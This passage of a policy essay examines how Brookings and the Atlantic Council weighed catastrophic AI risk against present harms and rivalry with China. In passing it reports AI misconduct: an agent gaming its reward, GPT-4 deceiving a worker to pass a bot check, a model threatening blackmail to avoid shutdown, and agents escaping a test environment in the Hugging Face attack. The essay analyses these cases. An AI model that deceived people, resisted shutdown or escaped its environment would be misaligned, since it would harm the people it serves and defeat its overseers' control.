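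The commission's case for safety rests on the same reasoning. It argues that thorough testing and independent checks give people reason to trust AI, that people who trust AI use it, and that wide use makes the country more competitive. Someone who feared a catastrophe could accept most of the policies that follow from this. The argument is weak because it values testing for its effect on public opinion. By this reasoning, a country whose citizens were enthusiastic about badly tested systems would be more competitive, at least for a while, and the commission did treat Chinese enthusiasm as an advantage for China. Its other argument for safety, that a serious failure could set the industry back by years, is stronger.

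#### Testing and advanced models

The commission discussed the dangers of advanced models most directly in one paragraph of the chapter on innovation, headed "Risks of frontier models and AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but the paragraph itself does not use the term. The commission named as dangers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and advanced cyberattacks. It added that the spread of AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision, made sound methods of governing AI more urgent.

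The commission looked to existing organizations for remedies. These included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that studies risks to public safety; the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had carried out more than forty evaluations of frontier models; and an international network of government testing institutes, which the United States had led before Britain took over. The commission called such efforts "paramount." To support them, it recommended that the United States lead the writing of common standards for safety and evaluation, and that the government pay for research into better tests.

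The commission gave no budget for either recommendation, although it named sums elsewhere. Federal spending on AI research had leveled off at around $3.3 billion a year, and the commissioners backed an older proposal to double the non-defense part every year until it reached $32 billion. They also noted that a program to give academics computing power was receiving about $30 million a year, while its planners had asked for $2.6 billion over six years.

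The chapters on innovation, talent and governance contain 29 recommendations between them. Fourteen are about talent, including visas, school curricula and labor statistics. Only the two on standards and tests are mainly about safety.

In the governance chapter, the commission asked for a federal framework of mandatory and voluntary standards that would sort uses of AI by risk, require companies to disclose information and provide for incident reporting. Incident reporting is probably the most relevant to loss of control, because officials could learn what had gone wrong from a report on an escape like the one OpenAI disclosed the following month. The chapter contains no proposal for compulsory testing before release or for a power to block a release. The commissioners did warn that a poorly designed federal law could override state rules meant to protect public safety and civil rights.

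#### Security and the race

Mythos had more influence on the findings about security. There the commission used the word "catastrophic" for a scenario in which America's adversaries field game-changing cyber capabilities first. It therefore considered it essential to keep the lead, which would give governments, companies and allies time to strengthen their defenses. Amodei also valued a lead for the time it provides, but the commission wanted to use that time to build defenses and did not suggest slowing down in this passage.

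Its most concrete protective measures are in the chapter on supply chains. The commission recommends that Congress properly fund the national database of software vulnerabilities and make sure the federal cybersecurity agency has enough staff. It also wants the government to replace the board it dissolved, which had investigated major cyber incidents, and to pay for independent security audits of critical open-source software. These measures would make a disaster less likely whether criminals, a foreign army or an escaped AI system launched the attack, so the commission did more about catastrophic risk than its vocabulary suggests.

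It was also more critical of the race than its title suggests. The commissioners complained that Americans concentrated on the next generation of models and on a race to AGI driven by Silicon Valley, while China was trying to get AI into 70 percent of its economy by 2027. Only 13 percent of American manufacturing and 8 percent of the transportation sector used AI. The commission objected that the race distracted the country from putting existing AI to work, which is different from the reason a safety researcher might give for wanting less emphasis on reaching AGI first.

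Kempe's column on the report, published the same day, was mostly about public distrust of AI. Graduating students were booing speakers who mentioned AI, and thousands of people in Salt Lake City had protested against a data center planned for 40,000 acres of Utah. Kempe saw these misgivings chiefly as a handicap in the contest with China, which was pushing ahead without them. He didn't return to his April question about racing ahead regardless of the consequences. He wrote that the most important debate was "no longer whether or how fast the technology will advance", but whether the United States and its partners could guide an advance he called inevitable. Within four months, however, the heads of the leading laboratories were publicly debating the pace of AI development.

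### Two interventions in the summer

That June, Council experts also commented on an executive order about AI from President Trump. The order set up a separate process for evaluating models' cyber capabilities, a task that had originally belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, deBlanc-Knowles objected that companies might no longer know which agency to work with, or on what. She assumed that the government has a part in testing frontier models and questioned how the work was organized.

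In July, the Atlantic Council took a less welcoming view of government power in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Fable 5 was one of Anthropic's Claude models. The Council concluded that until Congress acted, American developers' flagship products "can be suspended with little warning." It introduced the shutdown as a source of uncertainty for business, though somebody worried about catastrophe might be glad that a frontier model can be halted quickly. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face the same month.

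### What the titles hide

A quick way to judge an institute's priorities is to sort its titles by subject. Ten Atlantic Council titles on AI from July 2025 to July 2026 sort as follows:

- Rivalry and American leadership, three titles: a comparison of the American and Chinese AI action plans, Kempe's November column and the commission's report.
- American policy, three titles: expert reactions to Trump's AI Action Plan, the article on the executive order and the one on Fable 5.
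- Allies and supply chains, two titles: a brief on transatlantic cooperation over AI and national security, and an article on Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on chips and minerals.
- International AI policy in general, one title.
- A warning about a particular model, one title: Kempe's column on Mythos.

No title mentions catastrophic risk, and only the one on Mythos comes close. On this evidence the Council had almost entirely ignored the subject.

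Judged by their contents rather than their titles, at least four of the ten have something to do with preventing a catastrophe, though the coverage ranges from a whole column to a single paragraph in a fifty-page report. The Atlantic Council describes *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, by Evi Fuelle and Courtney Lang, as a case for continuing the global discussion of trust, safety and evaluations, though the title sounds like a survey of diplomacy. Kempe's Mythos column covers biological weapons, the commission's report has a paragraph on frontier models, and deBlanc-Knowles wrote about who should test those models.

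The sample has its own bias, because eight of the ten titles appear as further reading under Kempe's columns, where editors would naturally choose articles close to his subject. It also starts in July 2025, so it cannot show how the Council responded to ChatGPT or to the 2023 extinction statement. The sample does show that sorting by title exaggerates the neglect of catastrophic risk, because an institute devoted to world politics tends to mention world politics in its titles whatever the article is about.

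### September 2026

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his call to slow down. The Atlantic Council published its first response shortly before midnight Washington time on Sunday, and two more on Monday.

The Sunday article gathered reactions from the Council's experts, which the Atlantic Council presented as an assessment of the companies' new commitments, the state of the technology and "the risk to the human race". In June the commission had treated existential risk as one of several public worries that held the country back, but now the Council was asking its experts about the risk itself. The experts responded within two days of Amodei's essay, and the article took about nine minutes to read, so it was closer to news commentary than to a research program.

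Kempe's column *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (Atlantic Council, 2026) argued, according to the Council's summary, that "the threat of frontier artificial intelligence" had to be first on the agenda when the two presidents next met. In November 2025 he had also started from a meeting between Trump and Xi, and had also thought that AI deserved more attention than trade. He then wanted the presidents, or at least Washington, to worry that the United States might lose the AI race. By September 2026 he wanted them to worry about the technology itself, though he still called its development a race and asked for a different way of running it.

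The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) is described as a piece about how concerns over "catastrophic risks to humanity" put AI at the top of the two leaders' agenda. Its full title also advises readers not to count the two men out, so the Council was at least treating a negotiated slowdown as possible. In June, its president, Frederick Kempe, had regarded the pace of AI as settled.

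The Atlantic Council could make this change while keeping its usual subject. Amodei's plan ended in agreements with authoritarian governments, so the danger of advanced AI became partly a matter for summits and verification, which people at the Council already knew how to discuss. Brookings approached the same danger that month mainly through regulation.

"Sidelined" describes the Council's commissions and Kempe's columns fairly well up to the end of 2025, when a column about winning briefly mentioned catastrophic harm. The word fits less well from April 2026, five months before the laboratory heads called for a slower pace. By then Kempe was writing about engineered biological weapons, and the commission was working on defenses against AI-aided attacks. But Kempe's spring columns don't discuss loss of control, and neither do the commission's overall findings or its chapter on governance,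 although agents that could act with little supervision were already in wide use.

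## The case that present harms deserve priority

The simplest explanation for the two institutes' record is that their scholars weighed the evidence and sensibly decided that catastrophic risks did not yet deserve much of their time. This fits Brookings better than the Atlantic Council, whose writers more often put China first. Others in Washington held the same view. On 14 September 2023, the day of Korinek's Brookings webinar on frontier AI, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, in which O'Shaughnessy (2023) wrote that AI's risks and remedies are "often more evolutionary than revolutionary."

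### MacCarthy's argument

Mark MacCarthy gave the fullest statement of this view at Brookings in *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025). He accepted that a machine more capable than people could be extremely dangerous. He disagreed with the AI industry mainly about when anyone might build one.

AI companies expected general intelligence by about 2030 because their models kept improving as they added training data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Exponential growth can also be hard to notice for a long time. MacCarthy gave the example of filling Lake Michigan by doubling the amount of water every 18 months. After 60 years the lakebed is almost dry, after 80 years the water is 40 feet deep, and five years later the lake is full.

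MacCarthy thought the comparison was misleading, since exponential growth in a finite system has to stop, and AI's seemed to be stopping. The industry had apparently recognized in 2024 that larger training runs brought diminishing returns. OpenAI's GPT-5 project had run into trouble, and the company had released the model as GPT-4.5, which still made up answers about 37 percent of the time, against nearly 60 percent for the cheaper GPT-4o. Instead, companies had started giving models more computing time for each answer. He wrote that this had brought smaller gains, and only in science, mathematics, logic and coding, where developers can train a model on questions with known answers.

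MacCarthy also doubted that more scale would ever be enough to produce general intelligence. In a March 2025 report by a professional association of AI researchers, 76 percent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to do so. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had said it would take "years, maybe decades." The usual proposed route from general intelligence to superintelligence is for AI systems to improve themselves by doing AI research. MacCarthy saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

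MacCarthy did take misalignment seriously. One game-playing agent had learned to go in circles collecting points, though its developers wanted it to win the race. GPT-4, told to get past a test that keeps out bots, had hired a person and pretended to have a vision impairment. An Anthropic model had sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down. MacCarthy described these as narrow systems, whose failures would stay within particular domains. He thought a badly specified goal in a general system could lead to a fight with humanity for resources and survival.

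MacCarthy concluded that there was "plenty of time" to solve the alignment problem, and that officials and researchers should focus mostly on more urgent harms. He hoped that work on existing misaligned models would give clues to solving it. But he wrote that building general intelligence before making progress on alignment would be extremely risky. His ranking of the dangers therefore rested almost entirely on his forecast of how much time remained.

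### The fuller version from 2023

An earlier version of the argument depends less on forecasting. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher and two AI researchers, made it in reply to the extinction statement. They accepted that some future AI might wipe out humanity, but argued that a global priority had to be urgent as well as important. The pandemic was continuing, they wrote, Russia had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. They added that AI was already hurting people, and that governments could act on those harms without waiting for an unpredictable scientific advance.

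Lazar and colleagues also distrusted some of the signers. They argued that industry leaders were asking for regulation that would further cement their own power, and that leaders who believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centers at once. They inferred that most signers thought runaway AI was a long way off. That inference doesn't account for anyone who saw a modest chance of disaster within ten or twenty years, which is alarming enough to justify a signature but perhaps not a shutdown.

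Their best-known point is that a "rogue human" using AI could probably do whatever a rogue AI might one day do, and do it much earlier. This is a good reason to worry less about machines with their own goals, but not to ignore catastrophe. Somebody who uses AI to make a pandemic virus is a rogue human, and Hendrycks had put malicious use near the top of his list at the Brookings webinar. An institute that followed this argument would have studied biological weapons and cyberattacks alongside discrimination and privacy.

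In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, also from 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues added that talking about extinction might itself be harmful. Legislatures pass only so many laws a year and researchers can't study every risk, so if extinction becomes a global priority, other problems will get less attention. They compared the concern to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected harm, so the unlikely disaster always takes priority. People don't set priorities like that. They spend little on deflecting asteroids, for example.

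They also argued that there would be warning. Before a machine could get rid of people, it would need a fully automated economy to maintain it, or control over weapons of mass destruction. Each step toward either would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. This is reassuring only if somebody is watching the checkpoints, which is itself work on catastrophic risk. Also, in 2026 Amodei was alarmed by AI speeding up the development of the next AI, which takes place inside data centers, well before anyone has automated mining or shipping.

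### How the forecasts turned out

MacCarthy's forecasts are easy to check because he was specific, and two of them have failed.

The first was that progress was running out. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on an index of benchmark scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With every developer's models included, the figure was 1.4. Progress as a whole sped up, though MacCarthy may have been right that larger training runs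 were bringing smaller returns in 2024.

The second was that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check that guess properly. However, the guess is consistent with what Anthropic told investors. Cotra (2026) reported in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

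Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimated how much help the researchers must be getting:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by software improvements that get more out of that power. If only the software side has sped up, it must be advancing roughly two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.
2. Finding those improvements takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, output rises with the square root of labor. Labor must then have increased by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times.
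3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which pushes the figure up to perhaps ten.

Cotra called the result very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff had informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. Figures like these are impossible to reconcile with agents that fall short of a technician. MacCarthy had also cast doubt on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by the scenario's own forecasters, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), found that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario by METR's figures.

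MacCarthy's claim that the newer gains came in fields with checkable answers has held up better. Models still do better in those fields than in others. In November 2026 METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But coding and mathematics, which have checkable answers, make up a large part of AI research, so he was wrong to find the pattern so reassuring.

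Other skeptics made a better case than he had. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared popular projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that models completed 80 percent of the time. The projected task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam still called the models' abilities impressive, and the data came from companies already using AI in their own research.

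It is also unclear whether faster research would lead to superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might still limit it. MacCarthy's doubts about runaway self-improvement are therefore more plausible than his doubts that AI can do AI research.

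His claim that failures stay within narrow domains has not held up. It was weak when he made it, because two of his three examples, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, were general-purpose models. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 did limited damage, but in it OpenAI's agents crossed from one setting into another, which he thought narrow systems could not do.

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of extinction talk, discussed that summer's events in *「超知能」近づく？* (2026), an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*. They attributed the hacking to poor security and objected that the phrase "runaway model" shifts the blame from a company to its product. They have a point about blame, and a company should answer for what its agents do. But poor security and dangerous agents can both explain the hacking, and weak defenses matter more when agents can exploit them.

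### Was the judgment reasonable at the time?

A forecast can fail and still have been sensible, so the scholars deserve to be judged on what they could have known.

In 2018 no AI system could do much research or break into a company's network unaided. The evidence about advanced AI was mainly theoretical argument and expert opinion. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recounts a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers in which most respondents expected high-level machine intelligence within a century, though their answers varied greatly. Harms from existing systems, such as the Chicago risk scores in West and Allen's overview, were already on record. Putting such cases first was reasonable in 2018, and probably for most of 2022.

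It was less reasonable to leave catastrophe out altogether. The median researcher in the survey put a 5 percent probability on outcomes as bad as extinction if machines reached human level. That risk deserves attention even after discounting it for the chance that such machines never arrive, and without assuming infinite stakes as Pascal did. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, makes the related point that the bar for taking an enormous harm seriously should be low. *ARCHES* argued in 2020 that AI could threaten humanity's existence without reaching human level, which somewhat weakens the reply that general intelligence was far away. A 5 percent risk might have justified a few papers among many, but the Brookings overview and essay series of 2018 and 2019 were not set up to produce any.

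MacCarthy's July 2025 article is harder to defend, because the evidence had changed by then. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* dates its first results to March 2025, four months before he wrote. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A month after MacCarthy's article, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. At 135 days, the horizon grows more than sixfold in a year. On this measure, language models were improving exponentially and at a rising rate, although MacCarthy had written that they showed "no signs of the exponential improvements" of 2022 and 2023.

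He had some excuse. ryan_greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had thought much faster progress plausible for 2025 and was struck by the lack of very large jumps. GPT-4.5 was underwhelming. Specialists kept underestimating AI well after July 2025. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR had measured one at roughly 12 hours, up from 5, although the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) said that the January forecast already looked much too conservative. Even Anthropic had trouble assessing its own position. In May METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risk from automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration at an earlier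 stage.

MacCarthy could therefore reasonably have said in 2025 that general intelligence was uncertain and that most of Washington's effort belonged elsewhere. But it went too far to claim that there was no evidence at all and plenty of time. He never asked how long it would take to prepare. If international rules take fifteen years to negotiate, a danger twenty years away is already fairly urgent.

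Experts still disagreed about priorities in 2026. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that most worried them for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8 percent, the centralization of power by 23.5 percent, disinformation by 22.1 percent, and dangerous capabilities by 21.6 percent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so the top risks did not lead by much. Expert opinion therefore supported work on disinformation, but it did not support an institute's decision to leave out weapons and dangerous capabilities.

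### Does work on today's harms prepare for larger ones?

MacCarthy, like Lazar and colleagues, offered some comfort to people who feared a catastrophe by arguing that work on present problems would help with future ones. Lazar and colleagues wanted institutions that reduce existing risks and can take on new ones as people learn about them. They asked why anyone would trust governments to handle a future AI if those governments would not do the hard work of handling today's.

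People on the other side agreed with much of this. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan had volunteered to help draft the extinction statement and collect signatures. In August 2023, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan 2023) answered the complaint that the statement distracted from present harms by arguing that present harms and the risk of extinction have the same causes. One is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. A health system meant its program to give care to the patients who needed it most, but the program measured need by past spending and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had spent less. The other cause is competition with little accountability, which leads organizations to deploy systems without enough checks. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with AI risk profiles to be more efficient, and wrongly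 accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

Their remedies would serve both camps:

- public oversight of computing power and data, including monitoring of who uses very large amounts of computing power;
- independent audits of AI laboratories, backed by a standards body;
- human oversight of critical decisions, and no lethal autonomous weapons;
- more money for making AI safe and for studying its effects on society, much of it outside the companies.

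Brauner and Chan admitted that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. They overlap in general measures such as audits, but much less in specific ones. An auditor can check a hiring tool for bias by comparing results for different groups of applicants, but needs other skills and access to the laboratory to find out whether an agent will break out of its test environment. Rules on how companies use AI with customers would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a developer's own test. Richards and colleagues saw a conflict, because limits on releasing open models might reduce the danger of an uncontrollable system but also make AI less transparent.

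Present harms can also add to catastrophic risk, which strengthens the case for studying them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes ways in which existing systems could worsen other threats to humanity's survival. For example, a public that no longer believes anything it reads would be hard to lead through a pandemic. A disinformation scholar at Brookings might therefore have been reducing catastrophic risk without using the phrase. But this only partly supports the first explanation, because it doesn't explain why so few colleagues also studied how AI could cause a catastrophe directly.

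### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The claim that talk of extinction is a distraction predates ChatGPT. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in August 2022, said that superintelligence makes a good story but is not necessarily the greatest risk. Britain's House of Lords later warned that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The responsible committee still declined to rule out catastrophe.

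If talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, an institute has a reason to avoid the subject besides doubting the risk. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out this argument formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract from the harms AI does today.

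Swoboda and colleagues thought the argument was missing its causal steps. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. The group was not neutral, since one of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, but the causal steps are still missing.

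Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, and how much they would matter.

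The table shows how much the extinction headlines moved the ratings compared with the control group. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the large number of tests. A low value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference that big.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (0.00) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
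| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (0.00) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

In all groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and worry about immediate harm stayed the same or rose slightly in every row except the last. In that row, readers in the second study thought immediate harms would matter less, by almost half a point out of ten. That result just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third study, though that study had no British participants and so was not an exact repeat.

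Warnings about extinction may have too little effect on the public to divert much attention from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns built around such warnings had not led to sustained public mobilization, but that concern about AI rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health.

Present harms also received attention in 2023, when extinction was most in the news. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" were about half a standard deviation higher after the spring's burst of extinction coverage than in the months before it. Searches for copyright also rose, but they tended to be lower when interest in existential risk was high, after controlling for general interest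 in AI.

Groups that campaign against present harms did not lose their funding either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which works on bias in AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in its 2021 grant. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. The clearest sign that existential risk was crowding out present harms was the Bletchley Park summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, although the British organizers said that other forums were handling present harms. The funding doesn't prove that talk of extinction took nothing away from the campaigners, because ChatGPT had raised interest in AI in general and they might have received even more without the competition.

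These findings are also limited evidence about Brookings or the Atlantic Council. Survey participants can report more worry about extinction without reporting less about bias, but an institute has a limited number of fellows and events, so a new program on frontier AI could well take money or staff from an old one on privacy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. To find out whether Brookings shifted resources in this way, someone would need to know which proposals its centers turned down in 2023 and why.

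Scholars may also have acted on the distraction claim whether or not it was true. If someone at Brookings believed in 2023 that every panel on extinction kept the victims of biased software from being heard, they had an honest reason not to organize one. MacCarthy came close to this reasoning when he cited "increasingly limited resources" as grounds for putting urgent harms first. His article did not mention Hoes and Gilardi's results, which had been published three months earlier.

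## The case that rivalry with China is the central issue

Doubts about how fast AI would improve explain Brookings' record better than the Atlantic Council's. Frederick Kempe, the Council's president, assumed that AI would become very powerful and asked which country would have it. Many foreign-policy scholars did the same, for reasons that don't depend on any forecast of when AI will match human abilities.

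### How AI became a race

In March 2016 a Google program beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, in front of more than 280 million viewers, most of them Chinese. In July 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed for China to catch up by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become a global leader by 2030. Hass and Balin, in *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a paper in Brookings' Blueprint series, observed that Americans were not used to other countries announcing plans to displace them. The plan also fitted the outlook of the Trump administration, which was already making great-power competition the organizing principle of its foreign policy.

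That September, President Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI "will become the ruler of the world." The following year, Brookings' *Artificial intelligence and the future of geopolitics* said it would be unwise to ignore him.

In January 2020, the economist Indermit Gill took up Putin's line in Brookings' *Whoever leads in artificial intelligence in 2030 will rule the world*, making an argument about productivity. Economists call an invention a general purpose technology if it changes both household life and the way firms do business, and Gill counted four since 1800: steam, electricity, information technology and AI. The time from invention to widespread use had roughly halved with each, from about 80 years for steam to 40 and then 20, so he expected about 10 for AI. He argued that countries can't skip a general purpose technology the way they can skip landlines and go straight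 to mobile phones, because each one builds on the last. He also thought that moving first brought large advantages. In his view, China was best at big investments, the United States at changing how businesses work, and Western Europe at sharing the gains. He bet on the United States to "call the shots for the rest of the century."

Gill was very confident that a lead would last, and this is the weakest part of the essay. If a technology spreads in ten years rather than eighty, a country that falls behind can presumably adopt it faster too. He did not explain why a lead won by 2030 should hold until 2100. He discussed wages and taxes but not machines that escape control. The Next Web's *Whichever country claims AI supremacy this decade will rule the Earth* (2020) presented his blog post to a wider audience as a Brookings report.

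By then Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and made rivalry part of its assignment. The commission's charter, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, directed it to consider how the United States could "maintain a technological advantage" in AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other thirteen members included executives from Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft.

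The commission finished its work in March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, China had the talent and ambition to overtake the United States within a decade, and advances in AI build on each other, which favors whoever moves first. The commissioners wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. They also proposed a steep rise in federal spending on AI research, which the Atlantic Council's own commission still backed in 2026.

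The commissioners did consider some very large dangers. They wanted biosecurity to become a top priority and only humans to authorize the use of nuclear weapons. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* also proposed regular high-level talks with China about new technology. But NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* covered more general AI as only one of five short topics on the frontiers of research, and it stressed how much existing systems differed from people. The commission's report was popular with defense scholars. CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published the same day, welcomed it as the start of a national strategy for technology as a whole.

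Policy soon went further than the commission had asked. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* had recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan normally refuse to license exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. For AI chips, it had recommended only controls on particular uses, to prevent human rights violations. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted both the machines and the chips. Allen (2023) described the purpose as choking off China's access to the future of military AI, and called the controls a reversal of nearly three decades of policy. Until then, Washington had restricted exports to China based on the buyer and the intended use.

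Biden's officials mainly wanted to keep China from reaching the most powerful AI first. President Trump kept the idea of a race but changed the policy. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" and calls for fewer regulations and wide adoption of American technology. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips abroad rather than withhold them.

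### Why leadership might have to come first

The strongest version of the argument is military. AI can guide drones and attack computer networks faster than people can react, so the commissioners thought that a country without it could not defend itself against one that had it. A big enough lead in AI would therefore shift the military balance, whatever either country intended.

The next argument concerns standards and values. In a January 2021 draft, the NSCAI described a feedback loop in which a platform with more users collects more data, which improves its algorithms and attracts still more users, until a few companies dominate. If those companies are Chinese, Beijing gains leverage over every country that relies on them. The commissioners saw China's surveillance of its Uyghur minority as a preview of how authoritarian governments would use AI, and feared that such methods would spread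 with the technology. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, made the same point at the Hoover Institution, saying that the winner would have "a leg up on shaping the international system."

Safety rules would then also depend on which country leads in AI. The United States can test and restrict the models that American companies build, but not Chinese models, and Beijing has little reason to accept limits proposed by a country it is about to overtake. So even someone who cared only about preventing a catastrophe might want to secure an American lead first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that the real threat to AI safety is letting any other nation set the global standard. Amodei's plan for slowing down also assumes that democracies are ahead and can give up some of their lead.

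The weakest step in the case is the one from an American lead to safety. A lead may make safety rules possible, but somebody still has to write them, and American officials have more often cited the race as a reason not to. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples. Vice President Vance feared that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment." If a country always has to go faster to protect its lead, it can never use the lead to make AI safer. But there is some evidence on the other side. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models, It’s About Compute* recounted how the Trump administration moved in April 2026 to hold back an American model in the name of safety, which its officials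 would have called crazy a month earlier.

### The objections

Some foreign-policy scholars disliked the race comparison from the start. Hass and Balin thought talk of an "arms race" concealed more than it clarified. They pointed out that the United States and China were both pulling ahead of every other country, and would be the first to face the same job losses and the same temptation to let machines make decisions in war. They wanted to protect a few key technologies fiercely and keep cooperating on the rest, such as health care. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) also argued for a mix of competition and cooperation.

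Ryan Hass later became director of Brookings' China Center. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (23 June 2026), he asked two colleagues the title question. Kyle Chan said no, because the idea of a race "flattens everything." R. David Edelman, who had been President Obama's chief cyber diplomat, agreed, and called the race mostly an after-the-fact rationalization of American policy. But he also thought the race was "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States, which a defender of the race view could quote.

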